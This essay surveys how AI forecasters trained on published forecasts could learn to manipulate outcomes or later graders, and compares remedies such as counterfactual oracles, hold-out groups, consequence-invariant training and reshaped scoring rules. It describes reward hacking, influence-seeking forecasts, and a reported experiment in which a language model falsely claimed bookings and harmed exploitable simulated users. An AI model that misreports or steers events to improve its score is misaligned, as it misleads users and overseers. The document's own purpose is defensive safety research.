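In a forecast chain, however, this protection may not cover the evidence route. A model grades the August forecast, and a developer can run that model as often as needed. Suppose the developer samples two August answers and makes a separate September forecast for each, with the August answer in the prompt. Both answers give the same number, but one is written so confidently that its echo weight is 0.8 instead of 0.5. As in the earlier calculation, that cuts its loss by 84%, so training would reinforce the confident wording. If a single September forecast graded both answers, they would have the same loss.

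A developer can repeat that comparison thousands of times in a day, whereas a funding round takes months and happens once. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to influence anything in a chain, the model will probably learn to influence the later forecaster before it learns to influence the event.

### Training on questions that have already resolved

Training can reinforce a model's influence on outcomes only if its forecasts affect outcomes during training. Today's forecasting models mostly learn from events that are already over, which their forecasts can't affect.

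In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, for example, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on questions taken from the news. They had language models write and filter questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a given date, using about 248,000 articles from June 2023 to April 2025. This left 52,183 questions. The model could read only news published at least a month before each question resolved. It wrote several answers to each question, and the training program graded all of them against the known result.

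The training method was a policy gradient, which would reward the model for influencing the outcome if it could. But the prime minister was already in office when the model wrote its first answer, so no answer could change the outcome. The response function was therefore flat, the second term in the slope was zero, and an honest answer earned the best expected score. The same holds for the models that Ye and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues trained on past events.

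The reward that Chandak and colleagues used would matter more if someone trained the model on published forecasts. It combines a bonus for a correct answer with a Brier-style score, so a correct answer given with probability q gets 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². An honest forecaster's average score is the square of the true chance, which is 0.81 for an answer with a 0.9 chance and 0.36 for one with a 0.6 chance. The ordinary Brier loss rewards certainty in either direction, but this score is positive only when the named answer comes true, so it would reward a model whose forecasts are published for making that answer come true.

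Training on resolved questions is a strong safeguard, but a forecast chain is meant for events that are still open. If the developer publishes the August forecast in August, the model's answers can influence the outcome during training.

### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Another reason for doubt is that a forecaster may never account for the effect of its own output. People debated this online in 2019, using the example of the Predict-O-Matic, a fictional forecasting machine from a story by Demski. John Maxwell argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019) that machine-learning systems treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate forecasts, but nothing would identify that device as the machine itself.

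Maxwell compared the machine with a stock analyst who plans to write that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. The analyst realizes that the column would make investors sell until the shares were no longer overvalued, and so looks for something to write that will still be true after publication. A program that takes in data and outputs a forecast doesn't perform this extra check unless someone builds it in or training produces it. The forecast isn't yet among the program's inputs while the program is computing it.

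Replying to Maxwell, Evan Hubinger objected that training favors simple models. He argued that if a system has to predict its own behavior, reusing its forecasting machinery is simpler than storing a separate description of that machinery, and that the system would then in effect recognize itself. Maxwell answered that this would make the system good at predicting its own output without making it aware of itself as a thing in the world, and they didn't settle the point.

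Lukas Finnveden agreed that a model trained on a fixed set of past events would probably behave as Maxwell described. But he argued that if the developer lets the model forecast real events and then grades it on what happens, training will favor models that take their own influence into account. Maxwell replied that this sounded like reinforcement learning, which was not the design he had in mind. Finnveden answered that a developer might set up such training while believing it was ordinary supervised learning.

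Finnveden expected a trial-and-error method to end up searching for fixed points. According to Treutlein and Hudson's later analysis, it would instead tend toward the best-scoring forecast, which is usually not a fixed point.

Others showed that a system can drift toward self-fulfilling forecasts without modeling itself or its influence. Demski described a person who often does what the machine predicts. The machine learns the person's habits, its predictions strengthen them, and the behavior becomes more and more regular. In Vanessa Kosoy's numerical version, A happens 99% of the time when the machine predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. The machine estimates a fixed chance for each outcome from past results and predicts A and B in those proportions. If it predicts A half of the time, A happens in 49.5% of cases, so it learns to predict A slightly less often. With full retraining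 in each round, the share of A would halve about every 69 rounds until A disappeared. The machine is right at least 99% of the time throughout.

In a follow-up later that year, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that this could happen and described other ways it could. One is repeated use. Suppose investors' reactions are well known, and a model with frozen weights publishes a new wind farm forecast every week after seeing its previous one. Its forecasts would climb from 0.30 to 0.40, just as they do under retraining. Two models that read each other's forecasts could do the same. A forecast chain has this structure, so a single chain can move toward a fixed point without retraining.

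In Maxwell's other case, a model treats some forecaster, perhaps a competitor's, as always right. If the model revises its account of the future until the account is consistent, it will arrive at one in which that forecaster's published number comes true.

So a model can drift from 0.30 to 0.40 without any self-awareness. To move from 0.40 to 0, it must either learn by trial and error with published answers or reason about how its answer will affect its score.

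### Four ways a model could come to exploit its influence

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a model could come to influence outcomes through its forecasts, even if nobody deliberately includes that influence in the gradient. The model might search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A selection process might favor models that exert influence. A model trained on historical data might start to exploit its influence once people read its answers. Or developers might build powerful models with a method that doesn't use gradients.

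Internal search seems the most relevant to Arun's proposal, which relies on a model that uses information about how it will be graded to seek reward. Such a model picks the answer it predicts will score well. If it also takes into account that investors will read the forecast, this leads it to answer 0. The stop-gradient result doesn't rule this out, because it covers only how training changes the weights, not how the finished model chooses an answer. Arun's restriction to events that the forecast doesn't substantially affect is therefore essential.

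The worry is that training on historical data can't distinguish between two kinds of forecaster. In another forum post, Hudson and Treutlein call a forecaster consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its answer and consequence-aware if it takes them into account. Both kinds give the same answers and earn the same rewards on resolved questions, and they differ only when people can react to the forecast. Hudson and Treutlein think a fully consequence-blind forecaster is unlikely to arise by default, and say they don't know how to make training produce one.

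This weakens the argument from resolved questions but does not overturn it. OpenForecaster's training did not reward manipulating anyone, and estimating what will happen is easier to learn than planning to raise a score through other people's reactions. But a language model has also been trained on text about bank runs and self-fulfilling prophecies, so it may be able to infer that its forecast could affect its score without seeing examples of this in its forecasting training. A high score on past questions is not evidence of whether a model only estimates outcomes or would also try to influence them.

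The stop-gradient result doesn't apply if developers train without gradients. An evolutionary method, for example, makes random changes to many copies of a model and keeps the copies that score best. If each copy publishes forecasts for its own set of wind farms, the copies that forecast 0 will survive. Current language models learn mainly by gradients, so evolutionary methods matter less today than selection on top of ordinary training. Researchers have tested that kind of selection directly.

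### Short-sighted learners with an outer selection loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a learner trained only to improve its current score would start altering its own future data if a selection process ran on top of its training. The process they used most was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and at regular intervals replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It also randomly changes the learners' settings, such as the learning rate.

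The first test was a prediction task. At each step, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero at the next step, and so perfectly predictable. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and lowers the error later. Learners trained with plain gradient descent almost never did this, but those trained with population-based training and a large population often did.

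In the second test, a learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's by 1. The learner was trained only on the current reward, so it should have defected every time, and it did when trained with a policy gradient alone. When the researchers added population-based training, many learners cooperated, giving up some current reward for a larger gain at the next step. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent selection.

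Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it shows that the learner has begun to influence its own future conditions, contrary to the design. Learners that had recently cooperated were receiving the benefits when the program compared scores, so the program copied them and the behavior spread.

Krueger and colleagues tested two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that added up rewards over a fixed number of steps, the learners cooperated only if that number was greater than one. A longer horizon is therefore enough to produce cooperation, and correlation between successive moves can be enough too. Krueger and colleagues also trained learners without an outer loop. These learners estimated the immediate value of each move and chose the better one 90% of the time. In three of five runs, cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90%. The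 learners mostly repeated their last move, so they usually saw cooperation rewarded with 0 and defection with −0.5, and the two moves came to look about equally good. A chain of forecasts could mislead a learner in the same way, because a model that forecasts 0 in September will usually have forecast 0 in August as well.

The third experiment simulated a news service. At each step a user arrived, and a small neural network predicted which type of article the user would click and displayed one at the top. Seeing an article increased the user's interest in that type, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically remained. The researchers had built these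 reactions into the simulation, so some change was inevitable, but population-based training increased it among learners with an accuracy above 60% and reduced it among those below that level.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. When one learner makes its environment easier to predict, the next learner to arrive benefits, so selection should no longer favor the learner that made the change. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level of learners without selection, although with 10 learners and selection at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

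In a forecast chain, context swapping would mean having different models make the August, September and October forecasts. If the August model made the wind farm's failure more predictable, the other models would get the lower losses on the later forecasts. This would help discourage a model from accepting a worse score in August to make its own later forecasts easier.

Short-sighted training would not stop a model from learning to influence the result that grades its own forecast. In Krueger's tests, a short-sighted policy gradient passed because influence increased only later rewards. A published forecast can increase its own reward by changing the result it is graded against. A policy gradient that passes the prisoner's dilemma test could therefore still learn to publish a forecast of 0 for the wind farm.

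### What later experiments have tested

Krueger's learners were far smaller than a language model. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, describes a later experiment in which researchers trained a language model on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model learned to claim it had made a booking when it hadn't, because this earned immediate approval. In a simulated therapy setting, only 2% of users gave feedback the model could exploit. The model learned to identify these users and behaved harmfully toward them, while treating the rest much as it had before training.

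This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to influence whoever grades it, even when the opportunity is rare. It is most relevant to the evidence route, where the grader is a September forecaster that reads the August answer. It is less relevant to the outcome route, because a user's approval comes immediately, while an election or a funding round responds slowly and is affected by many other things.

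Hudson trained models in a toy environment where forecasts could sway a decision, mainly to test a competitive scoring method. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on a chain of forecasts in which people or later forecasters could read the early ones. The closest experiments each lack part of this setup. OpenForecaster's answers had no influence on the events, Krueger's learners made no forecasts about a distant event, and the model in the feedback experiment was trained to please users.

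## Is it enough to train only on forecasts nobody has read?

Training can teach a model to influence outcomes only if the influence changes the model's grades. A developer can try to prevent that by grading only forecasts that nobody has read. Readers still get most of the forecasts, but the developer doesn't train the model on those.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a question-answering system of this kind, which they call a counterfactual oracle. The system answers each question, and a random draw decides what happens to the answer:

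- On a small share of occasions, the draw erases the answer, so that no person ever sees it. An automatic program stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the system according to a proper scoring rule.
- On all other occasions, the system receives a reward of zero and shuts down. People read the answer only after that.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the outcome, S is the score, and I is 1 if the draw erased the answer and 0 if it didn't. Only erased answers can earn anything, and an erased answer can't affect F. The best answer is therefore an honest estimate of F for a world in which nobody reads the answer.

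The wind farm's chance is 0.30 without a forecast and 0.2 + 0.5p after a published forecast p. The best-scoring published forecast was 0, because it discouraged investors. If a forecast of 0 is erased before anyone reads it, it can't affect investors, so the chance stays at 0.30. Its expected Brier loss is then 0.30, compared with 0.21 for an honest forecast of 0.30.

This holds even if the developer uses a policy gradient, because erased answers have no influence that training could reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which no path leads from the published answer through the real world to the reward.

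Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a toy problem, in which a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the prediction. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of its original amount plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network learned only from erased predictions, which nobody saw, and its error on those fell to zero. But it still predicted 6 for the company that earned 7.8 when the prediction was published. The formula implies a mean squared error of about 19 on published predictions across the 26 companies, however long training continues.

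The design works only for questions whose answers become known even when the forecast is erased. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment even when nobody has seen the forecast.

### Erased answers as training examples

Armstrong later described a version that needs no reward. The system predicts the next observation in a sequence, and a marker in the record shows when an erasure has happened. To get a forecast, the developer asks for the best prediction assuming that the marker comes next. The system makes that assumption every time, including the many times when people will read the answer.

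Wei Dai's forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in ordinary machine learning terms. In these terms, an erased question is a training example, the outcome is its label, and a simple program measures how far the answer was from the outcome. People may see the question, but the answer must not affect the label. Training continues while the system is in use, so the system can adapt as the world changes.

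The random choice of training examples matters most. Wei Dai takes this point from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which proposes choosing the training examples only after the system has answered. If the model can't predict which questions will be chosen, it can't answer those honestly and the rest differently.

It also seems better to skip training on published answers than to give them a reward of zero. Participants in *problems with counterfactual oracles*, a comment thread on the design, worried that a long record of zeros would confuse the learner. With a Brier penalty, graded forecasts almost always score below zero, so a reward of zero would also give a model that could influence the draw an incentive to get its forecasts published.

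### Withholding a whole chain

In a forecast chain, the August forecast has to stay hidden from investors, who could change the outcome, and from the September model, which could repeat the number. The developer therefore has to keep the forecast off the website and also out of the September model's prompt, its stored notes and any files it can search.

The developer can hold a separate draw for each forecast or a single draw for each question. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with three forecasts each, and each draw has a 10% chance of withholding. On average, the results are:

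| | One draw per forecast | One draw per question |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts withheld | 300 | 300 |
| Questions with the October forecast withheld | 100 | 100 |
| Questions with all three forecasts withheld | 1 | 100 |

Readers lose the same number of forecasts either way, but separate draws leave only one clean question in 1,000.

Separate draws do remove the direct incentive to manipulate, since a forecast that receives a grade still has no readers. But the grade then reflects other forecasts by the same model. When the October forecast is withheld, there is a 99% chance that investors have already seen one from August or September. Suppose no news arrives, the model gives the same forecast x at every stage, and investors react to any published forecast in the usual way. Training then settles where

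x = 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × (0.2 + 0.5x)

which gives x = 0.398, almost the same as the 0.40 that retraining reaches when the developer withholds nothing. Separate withholding has therefore achieved almost nothing.

The developer should therefore draw once per question and, if the question is selected, keep all three of its forecasts secret until the result is known. This doesn't slow training, because in September the developer can grade the August forecast against the September one without showing either to outsiders. The draw also must not depend on the forecasts' content. If the developer mostly withheld alarming forecasts, investors would learn to treat a missing forecast as bad news.

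A September forecaster trained only on clean chains is never shown an earlier forecast, so it doesn't learn how much weight to give one. In normal use, it will encounter such forecasts in news stories and market prices, and may give them too much weight.

### What withholding costs

If the developer withholds its forecasts on one question in ten and trains only on those, it loses nine tenths of the possible training examples. With 100 withheld forecasts on wind farms, the standard error of the success rate is 4.6 percentage points, about as large as the effect of publishing a forecast of 0.30. Reducing the standard error to one point would take withheld forecasts on 2,100 wind farms, out of 21,000 in all.

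The comment thread also raises the problem that learning becomes extremely slow if erasure is rare. One participant suggested training the model on other data first and using erased questions only to keep it up to date. For forecasting, most of the training could use questions about past events. But as AI forecasts become more common, more of those events will have been influenced by AI forecasts that people read beforehand.

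Readers also go without a forecast for the full three months, which may not matter much for a wind farm but could be unacceptable for a flood. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that avoids this gap by erasing forecasts only in the system's planning model, never in reality. The forecast is then only as accurate as that model's predictions of what happens when nobody reads it, and there are no real withheld cases to check those predictions against.

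### Hold-out groups in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem with risk scores. A high score leads doctors to treat a patient, who is then less likely to fall ill. If researchers refit the score to data from such patients, it will underestimate the risk for similar patients in future. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains that repeated refitting can converge on an accurate score, but that this score estimates a patient's risk after the treatment it has prompted.

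*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how a risk score can be correct and still be undesirable. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. The score might settle at 30%, because a score of 30% leads to mild treatment, and mild treatment keeps the risk at 30%. This score hides the 50% risk that would have justified stronger treatment.

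Their solution is a hold-out group, a random set of patients whose doctors receive no score. Researchers fit the next version of the score to this group alone. To choose the size of the group, they minimise the total cost

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose doctor uses a score fitted to n people. A larger group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more people without one.

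They applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a population of 5 million, with about 400,000 pregnancies between updates, the best size for the hold-out group was 10,271 women, or 2.6% of those pregnancies (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438 women). Another method gave 13,313 women, with almost the same number of expected cases (8,164 instead of 8,172). These figures come from published rates and synthetic data, not from a real hold-out group.

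The paper's rates also suggest that, over five years, the held-out women would have roughly 15 to 35 more cases than if their doctors had used the score. The whole population would have about 600 to 1,200 fewer cases than with no score at all.

The larger the population, the smaller the share that has to be held out. If the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best size for the hold-out group grows with the square root of the population, so with four times as many patients, the group only has to double. A developer with many similar questions could probably withhold far fewer than 10% of them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring toward a larger group, because results can worsen faster when the group is too small than when it is too large.

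In the medical case, the score may also affect patients in the hold-out group, because doctors who use it can learn its patterns and apply them to those patients. One remedy is to assign separate doctors to the two groups. Similarly, investors who have read forecasts for 900 wind farms can probably guess what the model would forecast for the next one. Separating investors this way would be much harder, since the same investors consider many projects.

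Giving some patients worse care for the benefit of others is ethically difficult. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines the practice in terms of beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that everyone would get a less accurate score without a hold-out group, but accept that in some settings withholding the score from even one patient would be unacceptable. Holding back a forecast is easier to justify for a wind farm than for a hurricane.

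### Forecasts from other models

A developer can withhold its own model's forecasts but not a competitor's. Suppose two developers train similar models on the same wind farms. Each withholds 10% of the questions by its own random draw, and investors follow whichever forecast they can find. When one developer withholds a forecast, the other has still published one 90% of the time. Both models then settle where

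x = 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.5x)

which is about 0.38. That is much closer to the fixed point of 0.40 than to the 0.30 chance without any forecast.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post raised this problem and suggested that developers share a random number generator, so that they all withhold forecasts on the same questions. This might work for a few large companies, but not for everyone who publishes forecasts. The damage is limited because neither model gains by manipulating investors. A forecast of 0.38 also correctly predicts what would happen if this one model's forecast were not published.

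Influence can also pass between models that never read each other's forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that one model's predictions can be "reflected" by another model that tries to anticipate them. In the simplest case, the two models are copies, and the developer withholds one copy's forecast for each wind farm and publishes the other's. If both copies always say 0, the published forecast scares investors away, and the withheld forecast has an expected loss of 0.20. If both copies always say 0.40, the withheld forecast has an expected loss of 0.24. These are the same losses as under direct grading, so a developer who chose the version with the lowest loss on withheld forecasts would again choose the dishonest one.

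Armstrong and O'Rourke anticipated part of this problem. They warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer has been erased, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. A developer can enforce that rule for copies of its own model. For models it doesn't control, *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that the predictor probably has to make forecasts for a world with no powerful AI systems. This would remove the influence of other models' forecasts, but there are no outcomes from such a world to grade the predictor against, and its forecasts might be of little use for predicting next year's wind farms.

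### Could the model exploit influence it never trained on?

A capable model may realise that published forecasts affect events even if it has trained only on withheld ones. Developers can't tell from withheld questions, or from resolved ones, whether a model would exploit this or only estimate outcomes. A commenter on Wei Dai's post concluded that developers would need "a rather unnatural kind of agent", which tries to minimise its loss while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome.

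Withholding deals with this worry better than training on past events does. If the developer grades only withheld forecasts, the model can't improve its score by influencing investors, even once people read its answers. This holds even if the model is aware of its influence. A model with a perfect understanding of investors still does best by answering 0.30 if its only goal is a good grade on the current question.

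A model with other aims might have a reason to give false forecasts. If it cared about its grades on later questions, it could use published forecasts to make those questions easier. Or it might want the wind farm to fail. Training only on withheld forecasts makes the expected penalty for dishonesty small when few forecasts are withheld. A false forecast of 0 adds 0.09 to the expected loss if the developer withholds it, but only 0.009 on average if the developer withholds 10% of forecasts, and about 0.002 at the 2.6% rate from the pre-eclampsia example. A low withholding rate therefore leaves more forecasts for readers but weakens the incentive to be honest.

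### A forecast for a world without readers

Even a perfectly trained model can give an answer that stops being true once people read it. For example, the model learns from withheld questions that the wind farm has a 0.30 chance, but when the developer publishes that forecast, the chance rises to 0.35. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer "describes the wrong world" if the outcome depends on what the reader believes, because anyone who asks the question knows they will read the answer.

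The error can be much larger than five points. In the hospital example, publishing the withheld forecast of 0.60 halves the chance of a bed shortage. But 0.60 is arguably the number people need, because it is the chance of a shortage if they do nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out to be self-negating. Doctors also want to know a patient's risk without treatment. An investor deciding whether to fund the wind farm, however, wants to know its chance after everyone has seen the forecast.

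The developer can reduce the confusion by labelling the forecast "30% if nobody reads this". Readers who know how investors usually react could then work out the 0.35 themselves, and the developer could help by measuring that reaction through a comparison of withheld and published questions. Publishing 0.35 would raise the chance again. Only the fixed point of 0.40 stays correct once published, and the developer can't find it from withheld questions alone. Heitzig's solution is to report a set of probabilities instead of one.

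The label also matters when the developer checks the model's accuracy. Of the projects with a published forecast of 0.30, 35% succeed, so the model would look too pessimistic in an ordinary check. Retraining it on those results would bring back the loop that withholding was meant to break. The developer should instead check the model on questions whose forecasts were withheld.

Another approach is to ask the model to assume its forecast will be withheld. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking for the probability of an event as if the answer would be deleted immediately. A second copy of the model then judges whether revealing the answer would do harm. This check could block a dangerous forecast of a bank run, but it wouldn't correct the wind farm forecast. The paper also warns that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, any probability might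 seem valid. Real withheld forecasts reduce that risk because they are examples of that situation.

### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to remove the incentive without hiding any forecasts. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they propose a system called Scientist AI, built around a predictor that learns from a fixed set of recorded observations. The predictor's target is the probability given by applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to those observations and a broad set of starting assumptions.

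They require the training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it must not reward or select a version of the predictor for what happens when people use its answers. This applies to the loss, the weight updates and the choice among saved versions.

The predictor may still forecast its own influence. When asked what would happen if someone published 0.30 for the wind farm, it should answer 0.35. A separate program, with rules that people can inspect, then searches for a forecast that would stay correct after publication, in this case 0.40. The published number therefore accounts for the effect of people reading it, which answers Heitzig's objection. If several numbers would stay correct, the program must choose one by explicit criteria.

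Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance formally. Possible futures can be relabelled in a way that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it would treat the relabelled predictors exactly as it treated the originals. A training rule that favoured one of two equally likely futures would fail, because swapping their labels would change which predictor it rewarded. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian answer has this symmetry.

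In one of their examples, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and published forecasts affect the direction. A predictor with the required symmetry can't steer the number toward +5 from every starting point, because it would also have to steer it toward −5. But the symmetry doesn't rule out steering the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image.

### What the safety theorem proves

The paper's main theorem concerns dangerous predictors. These are predictors that would raise the chance of a specified harm above a set limit, even with a filter that blocks answers it judges risky. The theorem groups predictors by their training loss and states that

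probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and training can multiply the share within a group by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, but it is hard to show that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either in practice. They argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the filter makes 10,000 specific mistakes. If each mistake had an independent 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, though, and mistakes with a common cause would be far more likely to occur together. Tests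 could show that R is too large, but they couldn't prove that it is small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal that points toward dangerous predictors.

The theorem has little bearing on the wind farm, because a model can discourage investors just by tending to forecast too low, without thousands of coordinated errors. Such a tendency could easily arise by accident, and the theorem doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes. For forecasts, the ban on rewarding consequences is more useful than the theorem, because it prevents training from strengthening this tendency when low forecasts happen to improve the score.

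The theorem covers only a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave interacting predictors to future work, so it does not resolve the problem of models in a forecast chain reflecting one another. Scientist AI also would not start from an existing language model, whereas Arun's proposal is mainly a way to get better forecasts from one.

### Could a live forecast chain meet the requirement?

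Grading published forecasts in a chain breaks the rule of training only on forecasts nobody has read. If investors react to the August forecast, their reaction affects the September forecast used to grade it, and therefore the next update. A stop-gradient doesn't solve this, because the grade already includes the effect of publication.

Bengio and colleagues allow a slower alternative, in which the developer waits until a training run is over and then adds what happened after publication to the next run's data, as ordinary observations. For a chain, the developer could collect a month of forecasts and results, freeze the records and train a new version on them. If each record includes the published number, the new version can learn how investors react to forecasts without being rewarded for causing the reaction. For example, it can learn that 35% of projects succeed after a forecast of 0.30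 and 40% after one of 0.40.

A developer could easily break this rule by accident. If the developer compared the published records of the old and new versions and kept the better one, the effects of publication would again influence which version was kept. Starting each month's training from the previous month's weights would also come close to a single long run in which the model learns from its own effects.

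Withheld questions fit the requirement better. A forecast that nobody reads can't affect investors, so the developer can train the August forecast on September's without rewarding any such effect. The developer would still need to freeze the data for each run, but could do so in small, frequent batches. It could also choose among versions by their losses on withheld questions, provided none of those versions had published forecasts that affected the same events.

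A live chain could therefore come close to the rule in practice if the developer withheld whole questions, prevented other copies of the model from discussing them and trained in batches. Proving that it met the formal definition would be much harder. Bengio and colleagues call the definition strong and hard to test from a model's behaviour, and they have not yet worked out exactly how it relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

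## Can a different scoring method reward honest published forecasts?

Withholding some forecasts deprives readers of them, and it trains the model to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. A developer who wants to grade published forecasts needs a scoring method that doesn't reward influencing the event. The developer could change the scoring rule itself, ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond, or score forecasters against each other.

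### Reshaping the scoring rule

In the wind farm example, with q(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the forecaster gains more by making failure predictable than it loses by misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to choose a scoring rule for yes-or-no events that makes this gain small compared with the loss.

Every proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex curve G(p), which gives the expected score of a forecast p that is exactly right. The curve's slope, G′(p), is the forecaster's gain from a small rise in the event's true chance. Its curvature, G″(p), determines how much a small misreport costs. At a best-scoring forecast between 0 and 1, the two incentives balance:

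p − q(p) = q′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

For the Brier score, this is the earlier equation, with p − ½ as the last factor. An exponential curve keeps that factor small everywhere, because the curvature of e^(Kp) is always K times its slope. The resulting score is

e^(Kp) × (1/K + y − p)

where y is the result, 1 or 0. The error is then at most L/K, where L is again the steepest slope of the response function. A developer who knows a limit on how strongly people react can make the error as small as desired by raising K. For the wind farm, the best-scoring forecast is 0.40 + 1/K.

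| K | Best-scoring forecast | True chance afterwards | Error | Cost of a small misreport at 0.75, relative to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 12 times |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 148 times |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 72 billion times |

As the last column shows, with K at 50 a model would have almost no reason to be accurate about projects with a low chance of success. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accurate forecasts near 2/3 and a few cents for accurate forecasts near 1/2. They prove that any rule with a similar guarantee has this problem, even if the developer only cares about forecasts between 1/4 and 3/4. The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster finds the exact optimum, but a trained model may stop far short of it where the stakes are tiny. Setting K to 5 avoids extreme stakes, but the error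 is then 0.10, hardly better than the 0.11 of the ordinary logarithmic score.

With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A forecast over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. Contour lines on the bowl connect forecasts that would score equally well if they were true. A forecaster who misreports along a contour loses very little score where the contour is nearly straight. Whatever the shape of the bowl, some contours must have long, gently bending stretches because they have to fit inside the triangle. The proof constructs a case in which people respond to such a misreport by moving the true probabilities up the bowl, where scores are better, and the forecaster gains more from this than the misreport lost.

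Splitting the question into three yes-or-no questions doesn't help if the forecaster cares about the total score, because the sum of the three scores is itself a proper scoring rule for the whole forecast. But the error that the proof shows to be unavoidable is small. For a steepest slope of 0.5, it is a little over 0.005, compared with an average error of 0.100 in the five-outcome simulations with the Brier score. So a good enough scoring rule may still exist, even though the theorem shows that none can eliminate the error entirely.

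### Forecasts for each possible response

A published forecast affects an event through how people respond to it, so a forecaster could give a separate forecast for each possible response. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be right, and the best-scoring one is exactly 70%, which leaves the patient without the extra care. Forecasting both risks would be correct and would lead the doctors to the right decision.

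However, only the option that the doctors choose produces a result, so they can grade only one of the two forecasts. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how a forecaster can exploit this. In a version of their example, an agency will fund one of two projects and wants the one more likely to succeed. Project A has a 0.50 chance of success and project B has a 0.25 chance. The forecaster receives a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a higher score is better.

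If the forecaster is honest, the agency funds A, and the expected score is ln 0.50 = −0.693. If it says A has only a 0.20 chance and tells the truth about B, the agency funds B, and the expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562. As with the false traffic warning about Route A, the lie has a higher expected score because it steers people to the more predictable option.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. Rewarding the forecaster according to how good the result is could prevent it, but the developer would have to put a value on every possible outcome.

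Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), solve the problem with random choice. The decision maker gives every option some chance of selection and divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the option selected. For example, if the agency funds A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, it multiplies scores for B by 20 and scores for A by about 1.05. The expected total is

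0.95 × (score for A / 0.95) + 0.05 × (score for B / 0.05) = score for A + score for B

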